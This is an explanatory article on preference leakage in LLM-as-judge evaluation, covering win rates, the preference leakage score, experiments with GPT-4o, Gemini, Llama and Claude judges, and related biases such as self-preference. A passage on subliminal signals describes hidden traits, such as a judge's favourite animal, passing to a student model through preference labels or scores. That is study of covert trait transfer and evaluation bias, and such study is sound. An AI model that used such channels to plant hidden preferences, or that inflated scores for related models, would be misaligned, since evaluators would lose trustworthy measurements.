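# Preference leakage and benchmark-specific annotation overfitting in LLM-as-judge evaluation

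## How language models came to grade one another

LLM-as-judge evaluation uses one large language model, the judge, to grade the answers of another. Developers use it to compare versions of a chatbot, leaderboard operators to rank models from rival companies, and researchers to test whether a new training method helped. Judges can err in many ways, two of which start in training. In preference leakage, a judge overrates a model that was trained on output from the judge or a closely related model. In annotation overfitting, a judge learns the habits of one dataset's annotators and then grades poorly on other datasets.

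### Why models do the grading

A short program can mark the reply to a question with one right answer, but no such program exists for a request like "write to my landlord about the deposit". The older automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that an answer shares with a reference text. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model judges, notes that these measures do badly on open-ended tasks. Two good letters may share hardly a phrase. People can grade such answers, but this is slow and expensive.

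Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in place of human judges. They did so because multiple-choice tests such as MMLU barely distinguished chatbots from the base models they were built on, even though users strongly preferred the chatbots. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of answers by six models, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two humans.

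Agreement varied widely around that average. It was close to 100% where one model was far better than the other, but fell to roughly 70% where the two were about equal. The lower figure is more relevant here because a judge's bias matters most when two models are close.

### One comparison and one score

In pairwise judging, the judge receives a question and two answers, marked A and B, with instructions to weigh helpfulness and accuracy and to end with "A", "B" or "tie". For example, a tenant might ask for a letter to a landlord who is withholding the deposit over scuffed paint. Model P writes four polite sentences requesting a list of deductions, and Model Q writes a full page with headings, legal background and a template. Suppose Q's letter is shown second, as B, and the verdict is B. The evaluator then runs the judge again with the order reversed. If the verdict is now A, the judge has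 picked Q's letter twice, and Q wins. If it is B again, position decided the verdict, and the evaluator records a tie.

The second run is worth its cost because judges often change their verdict when the answers are swapped. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers and found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65.0% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 23.8%. Newer models are more consistent, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed to hold consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

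In single-answer grading, the judge receives the question and one letter and returns a score, such as 7 out of 10 for P's letter and, in a separate run, 8 for Q's. This requires fewer judgments when there are many models, since ten models need ten sets of scores but form 45 pairs to compare. However, absolute scores can miss small differences and may shift more when the evaluator changes the judge.

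For maths questions, an evaluator can add a reference solution to the judge's instructions. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, doing so cut GPT-4's grading failures from 14 to 3 out of 20. A reference solution can't show which of the two letters is better, though. A tenant in a hurry might well prefer P's four sentences, and Q's extra point partly reflects the judge's taste.

### Win rate

To get from verdicts to a ranking, evaluators count wins. A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons in which the judge picks that model's answer. Some judges return a probability in place of a flat verdict, and then the win rate is an average. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate of a model m over a baseline model b as

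winrate(m, b) = 100 × the average over all questions x of f(z_m, z_b, x)

where z_m and z_b are the two models' answers to x, and f is the judge's probability that z_m is the better one. With three questions and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate is 60%. The win rates of m over b and of b over m add up to 100%, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

A model's win rate depends on both its opponent and the judge, so the same answers can get a different win rate from a different judge. Experiments on preference leakage change the judge and measure which models' win rates rise.

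### The test beds

MT-Bench, built by Zheng and colleagues, is one of four benchmarks that recur in the experiments. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to maths. GPT-4 usually scores the model's answer in each turn out of 10, and the model's result is the average of the 160 scores.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo both supplies the baseline answers and judges the comparisons. Its early win rates depended heavily on answer length. The baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be brief and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length difference to zero. With this correction, the same prompts moved the win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The method works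 for length because length is easy to measure, but a judge's preference for a certain tone is harder to include in a regression.

Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, used GPT-4 Turbo to pick out demanding prompts from 200,000 real user prompts. A judge compares each answer with one by an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, so evaluating a model takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20. Among the 20 leading models they compared, confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench.

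All of these are compared against human votes from LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena in 2023 and is now called Arena. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Benchmark builders try to predict the resulting ranking, although Dubois and colleagues call it only a silver standard because voters too may judge by surface features.

By late 2026, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and the original Arena-Hard were of historical interest. All three use judges from the GPT-4 generation, and the top-scoring systems in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a record of 72 models' results, date from 2024. Arena, the fourth, is still active. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported more than 10 million votes by June 2026 and annualized revenue of $100 million from its paid evaluation service.

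Model judges now grade longer work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA v2.1, in which models carry out tasks from 44 occupations and submit files. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares the results on 220 tasks in pairs, and the firm converts the outcomes into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the gap between two players' ratings gives the expected win rate. AA-Briefcase, another of the firm's current tests, combines pairwise grading with a rubric (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most of the figures on preference leakage come from older benchmarks, but the form of judging studied there is still in daily use.

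### Training on another model's text

Developers use strong models to write training data as well as to judge other models. They collect prompts, have a strong model (the generator) answer them, and train a smaller or newer model (the student) on the result. This works, and it costs far less than paying people to write the data.

In an early example, Vicuna's developers trained LLaMA, a raw model, on conversations that users had held with ChatGPT. Zheng and colleagues reported that some 3,000 selected conversations raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 2.74 to 5.95 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, and from 35.2 to 37.3 on the knowledge test MMLU. They concluded that a small, good dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, and perhaps people too. Much of the MT-Bench gain surely reflects better answers, since a raw model barely follows instructions. But the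 training text came from GPT-4's own family, and the experiment could not separate better answers from ones more familiar to GPT-4.

A developer can pass information from a generator to a student in several ways, and the amount that leaks depends on the method. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which named the problem, compared three of them.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the student to reproduce the generator's answers. For each prompt x and generator's answer y, training adjusts the student's weights to lower −log P(y | x), which makes that exact answer more probable, word by word. The student learns the generator's phrasing, layout and tendency to end with a bulleted list as well as the content, because the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

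*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) works on pairs of answers. Somebody marks one answer to x as better (y₊) and the other as worse (y₋), and training lowers

−log σ( β [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] )

Here π is the student, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this training, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how closely the student stays to its starting point. Training should make the student favour the better answer over the worse one more than it did at the start. In the experiment of Li, Sun and colleagues, the student first learned from human-written data, and the generator then contributed only its choices between two given answers.

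With *in-context learning*, the evaluator puts a few worked examples into the prompt, in this case four question-and-answer pairs written by the generator. The student imitates them while they remain in the prompt, and its weights do not change.

### Prompted judges, fine-tuned judges and their examiners

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that gets its task through instructions alone, like GPT-4 in MT-Bench. A fine-tuned judge is trained further on labelled judgments. *FairJudge* (2026) names JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus as examples. Fine-tuned judges are attractive because they are usually small and open, so a laboratory can run one on its own machines without paying for every call or risking that a company will change or withdraw the model mid-study.

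Fine-tuning a judge requires many labels. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe two main sources, human and synthetic. Human labels are good but scarce. Synthetic labels often come from GPT-4, which has written verdicts, explanations and even deliberately faulty answers for training judges. JudgeLM, for example, was trained on GPT-4's verdicts. A fine-tuned judge can thus itself be a student model, trained on another model's output to grade answers rather than write them.

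Researchers test a judge's accuracy on a judge benchmark, which is a set of questions, each with two or more answers and a label for the best one. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge's choice matches the label, so guessing between two answers yields about 50%. *JudgeBench* (2024) reports that GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging instructions, a respectable judge at the time, scored only 56.57% on its answer pairs.

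This kind of accuracy is only as reliable as the labels. Some test sets make the right choice clear by design. LLMBar, for instance, includes pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong but superficially appealing. In other test sets, the label is a person's opinion. Feng and colleagues point out that human labellers agreed with each other only 63% of the time on MT-Bench and 66% on AlpacaFarm, an earlier dataset. The MT-Bench figure counts ties as a third possible verdict; without ties, agreement in the same labelling effort was 81%. Still, when Zheng and colleagues showed labellers GPT-4's reasoning for verdicts they disagreed with, the labellers were willing to switch in 34% of cases.

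Feng and colleagues prefer to test judges without labels, by checking that a judge's verdicts stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped and contain no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This detects erratic judges, but a judge that always preferred its own student model would pass.

### Contamination, the familiar problem

Evaluators have long known that the web pages a model learns from may include test questions, perhaps with their answers. The model can then recall answers instead of reasoning, which raises its score without improving its ability. This is called data contamination, or data leakage. Li, Chiang and colleagues note that fixed public benchmarks are especially exposed to it because more copies of them appear online every year. To defend against it, evaluators can search the training data for overlap with the test or keep writing new questions.

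Neither defence prevents preference leakage. It can occur even if the student model has never seen a test question, because the student writes in a style that the judge favours. Changing the questions doesn't remove that advantage if the judge stays the same. Annotation overfitting is the corresponding problem in the judge. A judge can score well on held-out items from its own benchmark, even though it saw none of them in training, because the same labellers marked them using the same guidelines as for the training items.

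### Four roles

There are four roles: the generator that writes training answers, the student that learns from them, the judge that grades the student, and the labeller whose verdicts train or test the judge. One model can fill several, and GPT-4 has served as generator, judge and labeller. Li, Sun and colleagues examined AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all used GPT-4 as judge, and found that the rankings included models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which had learned from GPT-4 or related models.

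Preference leakage occurs when the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. A judge can also overfit to the annotations in its own training data, learning one set of labellers' habits as if they were quality in general. A judge that is only prompted avoids this overfitting but can still show preference leakage, while a fine-tuned judge is open to both. If GPT-4 labelled the judge's training data and also wrote the student's, the judge may favour that student even if the judge is not a GPT model.

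## What preference leakage is and what it is not

Preference leakage occurs when a judge related to the generator gives the student a higher score than an unrelated judge of equal ability would. This definition comes from *Preference Leakage* by Li and colleagues, which came out in February 2025 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The unrelated judge's score serves as the baseline for deciding whether the related judge overrates the student. The definition also attributes the higher score to features that the student's answers picked up from the generator, such as style, format and wording, which the related judge tends to reward.

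Written as an inequality, the definition is

E[ S_J(y | x) ] > E[ S_J′(y | x) ]

where x is a prompt, y is the student's answer, S_J(y | x) is the score that judge J gives that answer, and E is the average over prompts and answers. J is related to the generator. J′ is unrelated to it but assesses quality about as well as J does.

Suppose GPT-4o wrote the training data for a student model that drafts letters to landlords. If GPT-4o gives the letters 7.8 out of 10 on average, and an equally able judge with no tie to GPT-4o gives them 7.2, the 0.6-point gap is preference leakage.

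### The comparison judge

J′ is hypothetical because nobody can build a judge that matches GPT-4o in everything except its tie to GPT-4o. An evaluator has to use a real model from another company, which will differ in other ways too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges' preferences vary considerably and warned that accuracy figures can hide this. One of its four judges, Skywork, lacked the length bias of the other three. Two judges with the same accuracy may therefore disagree about a student for reasons unrelated to who trained it.

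Relatedness between models is also a matter of degree. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) aims to keep its judges separate, but acknowledges that its models, Yi-1.5 and LLaMA-3, probably share training data such as Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web.

The inequality is also too broad, because it holds for a judge that scores every model generously. If J gives every model half a point more than J′ does, the student's score is higher under J even though J does not favour the student over other models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) raises this point about self-preference, and its statistical model includes a constant for each judge to account for this generosity.

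*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, deals with it by measuring how much a judge prefers a related model's answers beyond what human labels support, then subtracting the same excess for six control judges. The result is a practical proxy for the gap between J and J′. Pairwise judging also helps, because a judge's general leniency applies to both answers. Li and colleagues base their preference leakage score (PLS) on pairwise win rates.

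### Three kinds of relatedness

Li and colleagues list three ways a generator and a judge can be related. The simplest is that they are the same model, as when GPT-4o writes a student model's training data and then grades the student.

Inheritance means that the judge descends from the data generator, or the generator from the judge. Either a developer trained the older model further, or the newer one learned from its output. For example, JudgeLM learned from GPT-4's verdicts, so the judge descends from the generator when JudgeLM grades a student trained on GPT-4's data. Li and colleagues tested the reverse. They trained a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers, used it to write the training data for a fresh Mistral student, and had GPT-4o judge that student.

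Models in the same family share an architecture and much of their pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns language. An example would be GPT-4o writing the data and GPT-4 Turbo judging. Models in the same family also write alike. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a given answer. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time with four models from different companies, but only 59.8% with four sizes of Qwen 2.5. Guessing would give 25%. Some models in a family are more closely related than others. Li and colleagues put GPT-3.5 Turbo in the same family as GPT-4o, but found much less leakage between those two than between closer versions.

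### Similar biases

Several other biases also raise a model's score for reasons other than quality. They differ in whose text the judge reads and how the link arose.

| Bias | Whose text is judged | How the link arose |
|---|---|---|
| Preference leakage | A student's | The student trained on data from the judge or a relative of the judge |
| Self-preference | The judge's own | The judge wrote the text |
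| Family preference | Another model's, from the judge's family | The two models share an architecture and pre-training data |
| Teacher preference bias | That of the model that labelled the judge's training data | The judge learned from that model's verdicts |
| Data contamination | Any model's | The model met the test questions in training; no link to the judge |

Self-preference is the easiest to observe, because the evaluator knows which model wrote each answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical questions and found that every judge, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

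In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated family preference. They had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models compare answers from all four families, but no judge saw text it had written. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. Awuni and colleagues say this is not preference leakage, because their models were a fixed panel and no judge had supplied training data for the models it graded.

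The statistical model of Spiliopoulou and colleagues has one term for a judge's own text and another for text from its model family. Neither term covers a Mistral student model trained on GPT-4o's answers when GPT-4o is the judge. The two models are unrelated in brand and architecture, and the link between them is training data that the evaluator may never see.

Teacher preference bias is easy to confuse with preference leakage because both involve a model that learned from another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define it for pairs in which one answer comes from the teacher, the model that labelled the judge's training data:

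P(the judge picks the teacher's answer) ≫ P(the teacher's answer is better)

A judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts is biased toward GPT-4's answers if it picks them in 85 of 100 pairs when they are better in only 60. In this case the model trained on GPT-4's output is the judge, whereas in preference leakage it is the student being judged. The two biases can occur together, as when GPT-4 labelled the judge's training data and also wrote the student's.

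### Hard cases

Suppose a large Llama model grades a small one that never trained on its output. There is no generator and no student, so this is family preference, even if the resulting error looks like leakage. An evaluator choosing a judge can avoid family preference by checking the models' names, but needs training records to rule out leakage, and developers seldom publish those. If the small model did train on the large one's output and this wasn't disclosed, both biases may be present and the evaluator will struggle to separate them.

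A student model may also learn from a judge's labels without training on any text the judge wrote. The definition covers training on data from the generator, and labels are data, so this counts as preference leakage if the judge or a related model later grades the student. Li and colleagues tested such a case in their DPO experiment and found a much smaller effect than when the student learned to imitate the generator's text.

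A choice between two answers can pass on more than a view of their quality. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a student model write strings of numbers. A second copy of the same model, told that it loved cats, sorted the strings into preferred and rejected. After training on those choices, the student was more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect was weaker for pandas.

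Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar when the student received only a score for each of its own outputs. The student picked up the judge's favourite animal in 18 of 46 usable set-ups, though the shifts were small, and they detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Both experiments took the judge's preference from the probabilities it assigned to the text, a more sensitive measure than an ordinary verdict. Neither tested whether the judge then overrated the student. These results make leakage through labels plausible but don't show how much to expect.

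Preference leakage can also pass through an intermediate model. When GPT-4o trains one Mistral model and that model trains another, the second is never trained on GPT-4o's own text. The definition still applies because the generator (the first Mistral model) descends from the judge (GPT-4o), and Li and colleagues found the bias almost as large as with direct training. The definition sets no limit on the number of generations. The effect presumably fades at some point, but this has to be measured.

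Models from two labs can be related even if the labs have never dealt with each other. If Lab A and Lab B each train a model on ChatGPT's dialogues, and Lab A's model then grades Lab B's, this is a case of inheritance, because the judge was trained on data from the generator, ChatGPT. Models trained this way can closely resemble each other. When Sun and colleagues trained a Llama base model and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

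This situation may be common. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer, leaving Grok out of the training. When they gave it Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT rather than to the other models it had been trained on. This doesn't prove that Grok's developer trained on ChatGPT's output, since a model can pick up ChatGPT's habits from the web, but it suggests that an unrelated judge may be hard to find.

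Finally, a large gain under a related judge is not by itself evidence of leakage, because the student may really have improved by copying a good generator. Suppose its average score rises from 5.0 to 7.0 under an unrelated judge and from 5.0 to 7.6 under a related one. The 2.0-point gain under the unrelated judge is improvement, and only the extra 0.6 under the related judge is leakage. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) makes the same distinction for self-preference, calling it legitimate when the judge's own answer is better and harmful when it is not.

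### The argument that this is contamination

Li and colleagues call preference leakage a contamination problem because something from the evaluation reaches the student during training, though here it is the examiner's taste rather than the test questions. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Students inherit surface traits of their generator.
2. Judges related to the generator reward those traits more than equally able judges do.
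3. The traits are not quality.
4. So a related judge's score for the student is inflated.

There is good evidence that student models inherit traits from their teachers. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that students mimic their teachers' recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time.

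These traits can survive later training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Ten of the twelve had gone through further training with no new text from R1, yet the researchers could still trace all twelve to R1 from grammatical patterns alone. They also found that further fine-tuning on other answers can make the original source untraceable.

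The word "surface" is harder to defend. When Sun and colleagues had another model paraphrase chatbots' answers or translate them into Chinese, a classifier could still identify the source more than 90% of the time. Even from one-paragraph summaries, it was right in 58.1% of cases, against 20% for guessing. This suggests that a model can be identified partly by what its answers mention, which is not a surface trait. A student model might, for example, inherit its generator's tendency to include certain points when explaining deposits to a tenant. The argument doesn't depend on the word "surface", since it applies to any inherited trait that related judges overrate. But it is harder to argue that a trait is separate from quality when it affects the content of an answer.

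Familiarity is the leading candidate explanation for why judges overrate answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, and found that text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable per token as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the effect, because something else could make a text both easier to predict and better liked. If familiarity does matter, a student model that imitates the judge should also benefit from it.

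In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) question whether a judge that picks its own wrong answer is showing self-preference. Judges make mistakes on hard questions, so the judge might have picked another model's wrong answer too. When the researchers compared judges' votes for their own poor answers with their votes for other models' equally poor ones, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance. Related judges may also often be making mistakes rather than favoring the models they are related to.

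Ordinary judging errors would not systematically favour a judge's own student. Li and colleagues gave the same pairs of students to both of the models that had trained them, and in four of six pairings the verdicts shifted clearly towards each judge's own student. In the other two, both with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as judges, the verdicts barely shifted. The bias therefore appears with some judges and rivals but not others, and an evaluator can't assume it for a new pair.

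A student model can inherit factual errors from the model that later judges it. If GPT-4o has learned a wrong deadline for returning deposits, a student trained on its outputs will repeat the error, and GPT-4o will mark it correct. An equally able judge with different gaps in its knowledge would mark it wrong. Under the inequality, this counts as leakage, although it has nothing to do with style.

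The weakest premise is that the traits are not quality, since style may be part of what users want. A clearly laid out letter is more useful to a tenant in a hurry, so a judge is right to reward the layout. Human raters respond to style too. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) studied early models trained on ChatGPT's output and found that crowdworkers rated them highly for their fluent, confident and well-structured answers. If people like the generator's style and the student has learned it, the student arguably deserves the credit.

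In the same study, the imitation models did no better than their base models on factual benchmarks, and some of the answers written in ChatGPT's style were completely wrong. Readers can like the style of a wrong answer, so liking the style is weak evidence that an answer is good.

The rest of the answer comes from the definition, which compares a related judge with an equally able unrelated one. If a clear layout really helps the tenant, both judges will reward it, and that shared reward cancels out in the comparison. The argument requires only that a related judge gives such traits more credit than they deserve, even if they have some value. I find nothing in the objection that defeats this weaker premise.

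That reply assumes that the unrelated judge weights the traits correctly, and it may not. Suppose users like GPT-4o's layouts and the unrelated judge undervalues them. Then GPT-4o's higher score for its student is the accurate one, and the gap between the two scores measures the unrelated judge's error. Comparing the two scores can't show which judge is right. That requires people who read the answers without knowing their source, and even they may disagree about whether a four-sentence letter is better than a full page.

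If the premises hold, the student's score is too high, but its rank may still be right. When GPT-4o compares two students that both trained on its answers, both have the favoured traits and the advantage largely cancels, so a leaderboard where every model had learned equally from the judge might still rank them fairly. Real leaderboards mix students of the judge with other models, and there the advantage can raise a student's rank.

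On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and opponent, so its preference for its own answers counteracts the advantage it gives a model trained on GPT-4 outputs. That model's win rate could therefore be lower than a neutral judge would give. Its ranking would still be too high, because unrelated models face the same favoured opponent without that advantage.

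## Measuring preference leakage

The definition calls for an equally able, unrelated judge, which nobody has, so Li and colleagues used two judges, each related to a different student. Two models each trained a student, and both then judged the same answers from the two students. If there is preference leakage, each judge should give its own student a higher win rate than the other judge does.

### Three generators and six students

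The generators were GPT-4o (the November 2024 version), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Li and colleagues drew 30,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback, a public collection that pools instructions from several older datasets. Each generator answered all of them, which produced three training sets with the same prompts but responses from different models.

They then fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set, producing six students. GPT-4o's Mistral student and Gemini's Mistral student had the same architecture, prompts and training settings, and differed only in which model's answers they were trained on.

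Both starting models were base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet taught to follow instructions. The chat versions would have written better answers, but their developers might have trained them on another model's output, perhaps GPT-4o's, and every student would then have started with an unknown amount of leakage. The web text used to train base models also contains chatbot answers, but all three students of a base model share any habits learned from it, so those habits are a poor explanation for a difference between two of them.

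The judges compared the students' answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 with each other instead of with each benchmark's usual baseline. All three generators judged every pair of students, so two of the judges had a student in the pair and the third did not.

These judges all date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger models. The numbers are for that older generation, but the method works for any two models that can both write training data and act as judges.

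### The preference leakage score

Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The average win rate of student i under the two judges is

AVG(i, j) = ½ [ WR(i, i) + WR(i, j) ]

Judge i's relative excess, E(i, j), is how far its win rate for its own student lies above that average, as a share of the average:

E(i, j) = WR(i, i) / AVG(i, j) − 1

The preference leakage score is the mean of the two judges' relative excesses:

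PLS(i, j) = ½ [ E(i, j) + E(j, i) ]

Li and colleagues give the example of two Mistral student models compared on AlpacaEval, one trained on GPT-4o's outputs and the other on Gemini's. When GPT-4o is the judge, its own student wins 55.1% of the time and Gemini's wins 44.9%. When Gemini is the judge, its own student wins 63.2% and GPT-4o's wins 36.8%.

- GPT-4o's student averages (55.1 + 36.8) / 2 = 45.95%. GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points above that, or 19.9% of it.
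- Gemini's student averages (63.2 + 44.9) / 2 = 54.05%. Gemini's figure is also 9.15 points above, or 16.9% of it.
- The mean of 19.9% and 16.9% is 18.4%, which is the PLS.

The 18.4% figure does not measure how much a student's result is inflated, as a little algebra shows.

### What the score responds to

Without ties, the two students' win rates under one judge add up to 1, so two numbers describe the whole contest. Let p be the win rate GPT-4o gives its own student and q the win rate Gemini gives that same student. Write D = p − q for the gap between the judges and A = (p + q)/2 for their average. GPT-4o's figure for its student lies D/2 above A. Gemini gives its own student 1 − q, which lies D/2 above that student's average of 1 − A. So

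PLS = ½ [ D/(2A) + D/(2(1 − A)) ] = D / (4A(1 − A))

In the example, D is 0.183 and A is 0.4595, which again gives 18.4%. When the students are about equal, A is close to one half and the denominator is close to 1, so the PLS is roughly the number of percentage points by which the two judges disagree.

Suppose an unbiased judge would give GPT-4o's student a win rate of t. GPT-4o's bias towards its own student raises this by g, so p = t + g. Gemini's bias towards its own student lowers it by m, so q = t − m. The disagreement D is therefore g + m. The PLS contains only this sum, so it can't show how much of the disagreement comes from each judge. A gap of 18 points could mean that each judge inflates its own student's win rate by nine points, or that Gemini inflates its student's by 18 and GPT-4o is accurate.

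A bias that both judges share cancels out. If GPT-4o and Gemini both overrate GPT-4o's student by ten points, p and q each rise by ten and D stays the same. The PLS can therefore be zero even when both judges are badly wrong about a student in the same direction.

A different problem is that the denominator shrinks when one student is much better than the other, which magnifies small disagreements. If one judge gives its own student a win rate of 100% and the other judge gives that student 98%, the PLS is 50.5%, even though the judges differ on only two comparisons in a hundred. The real results are less lopsided, but the effect still changes an ordering on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o and Gemini disagree by 18.3 points about their Mistral students, while Llama and Gemini disagree by only 16.9 points about theirs. The second pair has the higher score, 19.8% against 18.4%, because Llama's student usually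 loses.

Arena-Hard also allows ties, so the short formula doesn't hold there. The published scores follow from the win rates only if a tie counts as a win for neither student. That lowers the averages in the denominators, so the same shift in verdicts gives a higher PLS. In the contest between the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, GPT-4o gave its own student 38.4% wins, 34.6% ties and 27.0% losses, while Gemini gave that student 18.2%, 39.8% and 42.0%, for a PLS of 28.7%. If a tie counted as half a win, that student's win rates under the two judges would be 55.7% and 38.1%, and the PLS would be 17.7%, about the same as on AlpacaEval.

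Li and colleagues observe that preference leakage scores tend to be higher on Arena-Hard, and suggest this is because its questions are harder or cover a different mix of topics. Ties alone may explain the difference. Across the six contests among the original three judges, the published scores average 17.3% on Arena-Hard and 13.2% on AlpacaEval. Counting ties as half wins lowers the Arena-Hard average to 12.9%. That way of counting is only a convention, though, and a judge forced to choose might well favor its own student in those cases too.

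### The results

After the main experiment, Li and colleagues added Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth generator and judge. The table gives the PLS, in percent, for all six pairs of judges.

| Pair of judges | Mistral students, Arena-Hard | Mistral students, AlpacaEval | Qwen students, Arena-Hard | Qwen students, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
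| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 16.5 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −4.4 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

GPT-4o and Gemini disagree enough to change which student wins. In all four of their contests, each judge ranked its own student first, so a developer comparing the two models as sources of training data would have got a result that favored whichever model was the judge. Llama and Gemini also disagree a good deal, but both ranked Gemini's student first every time, so changing the judge would alter only the margin.

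The signs of the scores in the table are the best evidence that the PLS, which only measures disagreement, isn't just picking up ordinary differences in taste between judges. If a judge's tastes were unrelated to which student it had trained, large negative scores would be about as common as large positive ones. Sixteen of the 24 scores are above 7%, and the lowest is −4.4%. The 24 scores are far from independent, because they come from four judges in six pairs. Counted by pair, the evidence is weaker: four of the six are clearly positive, and none is clearly negative.

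The scores also suggest that how much a judge favours its own student depends on which other judge it is paired with. On AlpacaEval with the Mistral students, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini raises the PLS from 1.4% to 19.8% when Llama is the other judge, but lowers it from 8.6% to 7.1% when Claude is. If Gemini simply favoured its own student more than GPT-4o did by a fixed amount, both replacements would raise the score by a similar amount. An evaluator therefore can't correct for Gemini's bias by subtracting a single number.

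### How stable the scores are

Li and colleagues tested whether the Arena-Hard scores in the six contests among the original three judges could be due to chance in which 500 questions were used. They used a bootstrap, which draws 500 questions at random from the set with repeats allowed, recomputes the score, and does this 10,000 times. If nearly every draw gives a score above zero, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the positive score. The scores for GPT-4o with Gemini and Llama with Gemini were significantly above zero for both the Mistral and the Qwen students. The scores for GPT-4o with Llama were not significantly above zero for either student.

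For Llama and Gemini with Mistral students, the bootstrap table lists a PLS of 7.4%, but the main table lists 13.1%. The other five scores agree to within about a point. Repeating the Mistral experiment three times gave a mean of 12.9% for this pair, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the 7.4%. Recalculating the score from the win rates in the first version of Li and colleagues' paper gives 13.1%, so that is the safer figure. Both figures are positive, so the finding holds either way, but the effect is little more than half as large at 7.4%. The first version also lists −6.7% for GPT-4o and Llama on Arena-Hard, where later versions list −1.5%. In this case, the win rates are consistent with the later figure.

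The wording of the judge's instructions matters more than chance does. Li and colleagues rewrote the judging prompts for both benchmarks and ran the Mistral contests again:

| Pair of judges | Arena-Hard, original and rewritten prompt | AlpacaEval, original and rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% → 38.7% | 18.4% → 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% → 15.8% | 19.8% → 17.9% |
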